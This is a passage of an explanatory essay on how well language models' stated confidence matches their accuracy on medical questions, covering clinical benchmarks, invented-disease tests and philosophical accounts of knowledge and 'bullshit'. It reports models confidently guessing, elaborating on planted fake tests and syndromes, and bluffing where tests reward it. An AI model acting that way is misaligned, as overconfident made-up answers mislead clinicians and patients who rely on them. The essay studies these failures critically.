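Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, each with a confidence of either 90% or 60%:

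| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |

The model is well calibrated at low confidence but overconfident at high confidence, with an average gap of 11 points between confidence and accuracy. It gets 128 answers right, or 64%. If it had given 64% confidence for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used the number to decide which answers to check. Doctors also need the confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

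*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 1,965 licensing questions and had them give a percentage confidence for each option. The models were hardly more confident when they were right (76.1% on average) than when they were wrong (74.4%). Weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 was right on 49% of the questions with an average confidence of 82%, while GPT-4o was right on 74% with an average confidence of 63%.

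GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% for right answers and 59.0% for wrong ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the spreads that Omar and colleagues report, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.60. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was about as informative, averaging 79.3% for correct triage and 76.1% for incorrect triage. That small difference seems to come from some cases being easier than others. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to versions of the same case, confidence didn't predict which were correct.

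The models wrote these percentages, which may differ from the probabilities they assigned to the answers. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to answers with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The average gap was less than 1 point before post-training and about 7 points afterwards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also describes post-training as making models less calibrated, though it makes them hallucinate less. So a model can contain better information about its uncertainty than it expresses.

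Doctors are not obviously better at telling when they don't know. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues had 118 physicians diagnose four written cases. The physicians were right about 55% of the time on the two easier cases and 6% of the time on the two harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A doctor who is unsure can look something up or ask a colleague, and these physicians could request tests and advice, but they didn't make many more requests on the harder cases.

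### Questions about things that don't exist

An invented disease directly tests whether a model can tell that it doesn't know something, because the model can't have learned any facts about the disease. Griot and colleagues, who made up the Glianorex, put some of their questions about it into a 2025 benchmark called MetaMedQA. The benchmark also contains ordinary exam questions, questions whose right answer is missing, and questions too flawed to answer. Most of the twelve models they tested hardly ever chose the option "I don't know or cannot answer" when they should have. Kalai and colleagues would expect this, since ordinary exams never give a mark for that option.

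Mahmud Omar also led a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine* that hid a single invented detail, such as a blood test or a syndrome, in each of 300 realistic cases. Six models accepted the detail, and often elaborated on it, in 50% to 82% of their answers. A warning in the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Accepting an unfamiliar test name is understandable. A doctor who reads one in a referral letter usually assumes that the test exists, because colleagues rarely invent tests. Explaining what the result means is much worse, since that requires making up facts. The effect of the warning suggests that the models could often have detected the invented detail but weren't checking for it.

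All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model doesn't get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions are not specific to medicine.

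The difference would matter a lot to a user, but an accuracy score would not show it. Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, so both score 60%. One guesses on 59% of the remaining questions and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The other guesses on 4% of the remaining questions and gives about 2 wrong answers, so 97% of the answers it gives are right.

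Frequent guessing is therefore not an unavoidable feature of language models. A low guessing rate alone doesn't prove that a model can separate the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But a model that declines most of the questions it would get wrong, and still answers a large share correctly, must have some internal signal that separates the two. Nobody has shown that this signal works as well for a patient's diagnosis as for a factual question. Answering a factual question depends on whether the model has the fact, but a wrong diagnosis may come from a plausible argument built entirely on correct facts.

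### Does a lucky answer count as knowledge?

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the dose of a rarely used drug. The chatbot gives the right figure, in the same tone it would have used for a wrong one. Most philosophers agree that a true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck, so whether the chatbot knew the dose depends partly on whether it was right by luck.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a thing only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false. By this test, whether a chatbot knows a drug dose depends on what it would have answered if the right dose had been different. If the dose is in many textbooks, they would have given the other figure, and a model trained on them would probably have learned it. Its answer depends on the facts, even if its tone never varies. A model that was guessing might have given the same figure whatever the dose was. The same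 confident sentence can therefore express either something like knowledge or a lucky guess.

Calibration can affect what a user knows even if it makes no difference to what the model knows. In an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man named Henry drives through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. He happens to look at the one real barn and thinks it is a barn. He is right, and his eyesight is fine, but many philosophers say he doesn't know it is a barn because he could so easily have been looking at a fake. Others think he does know. A doctor who can't distinguish a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones is in a similar position. If one answer in four is wrong, it is hard to say that the doctor knows the dose, even when the figure is correct and the model had learned it properly. If three in a hundred are wrong, the case that the doctor knows it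 is much stronger.

Reliabilists would reply that the doctor is justified in believing a model that is usually right. But whether the model is usually right depends on which answers one counts. The same answer can be grouped with answers to medical questions, answers about drug doses, or answers about facts that appear twice in the training text, and the model might be much more reliable in the first group than in the last. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the group. A useful confidence score would make the problem less pressing in practice, because the doctor could use it to identify the less reliable answers.

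### Is it bullshit?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue against describing models' errors as hallucinations, because the word wrongly suggests a system that is trying to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. They prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is in order to hide it.

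Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead the audience about their intentions, from soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for the truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to write human-looking text rather than to report facts. This would apply to its true statements, such as a correct diagnosis, as well as its false ones.

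One objection is that indifference is an attitude, so a system without attitudes can't be indifferent. This does little to weaken the argument, since Hicks and colleagues explicitly allow that the model itself may have no intentions. But if lacking concern for the truth is enough to produce bullshit, a thermometer produces it too, unless it matters that its makers designed it to track the temperature. If that does matter, the argument depends on whether language models are designed to track the truth in a similar way.

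The answer was mostly no for models that had only learned to predict text. It is less clear for models whose developers also reward answers that match a biopsy or laboratory result. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, which flipped some of Gemma 2's true-or-false answers, also suggests that what the model wrote depended partly on something related to truth.

The charge that language models produce bullshit fits some outputs very well. Frankfurt thought that bullshit is closer to bluffing than to lying, and Kalai and colleagues say ordinary tests reward bluffing. The charge also fits GPT-4 when it explained the advantages of a drug over the same drug under another name. The model could match the two names, but this did not affect what it wrote until the prompt allowed it to refuse.
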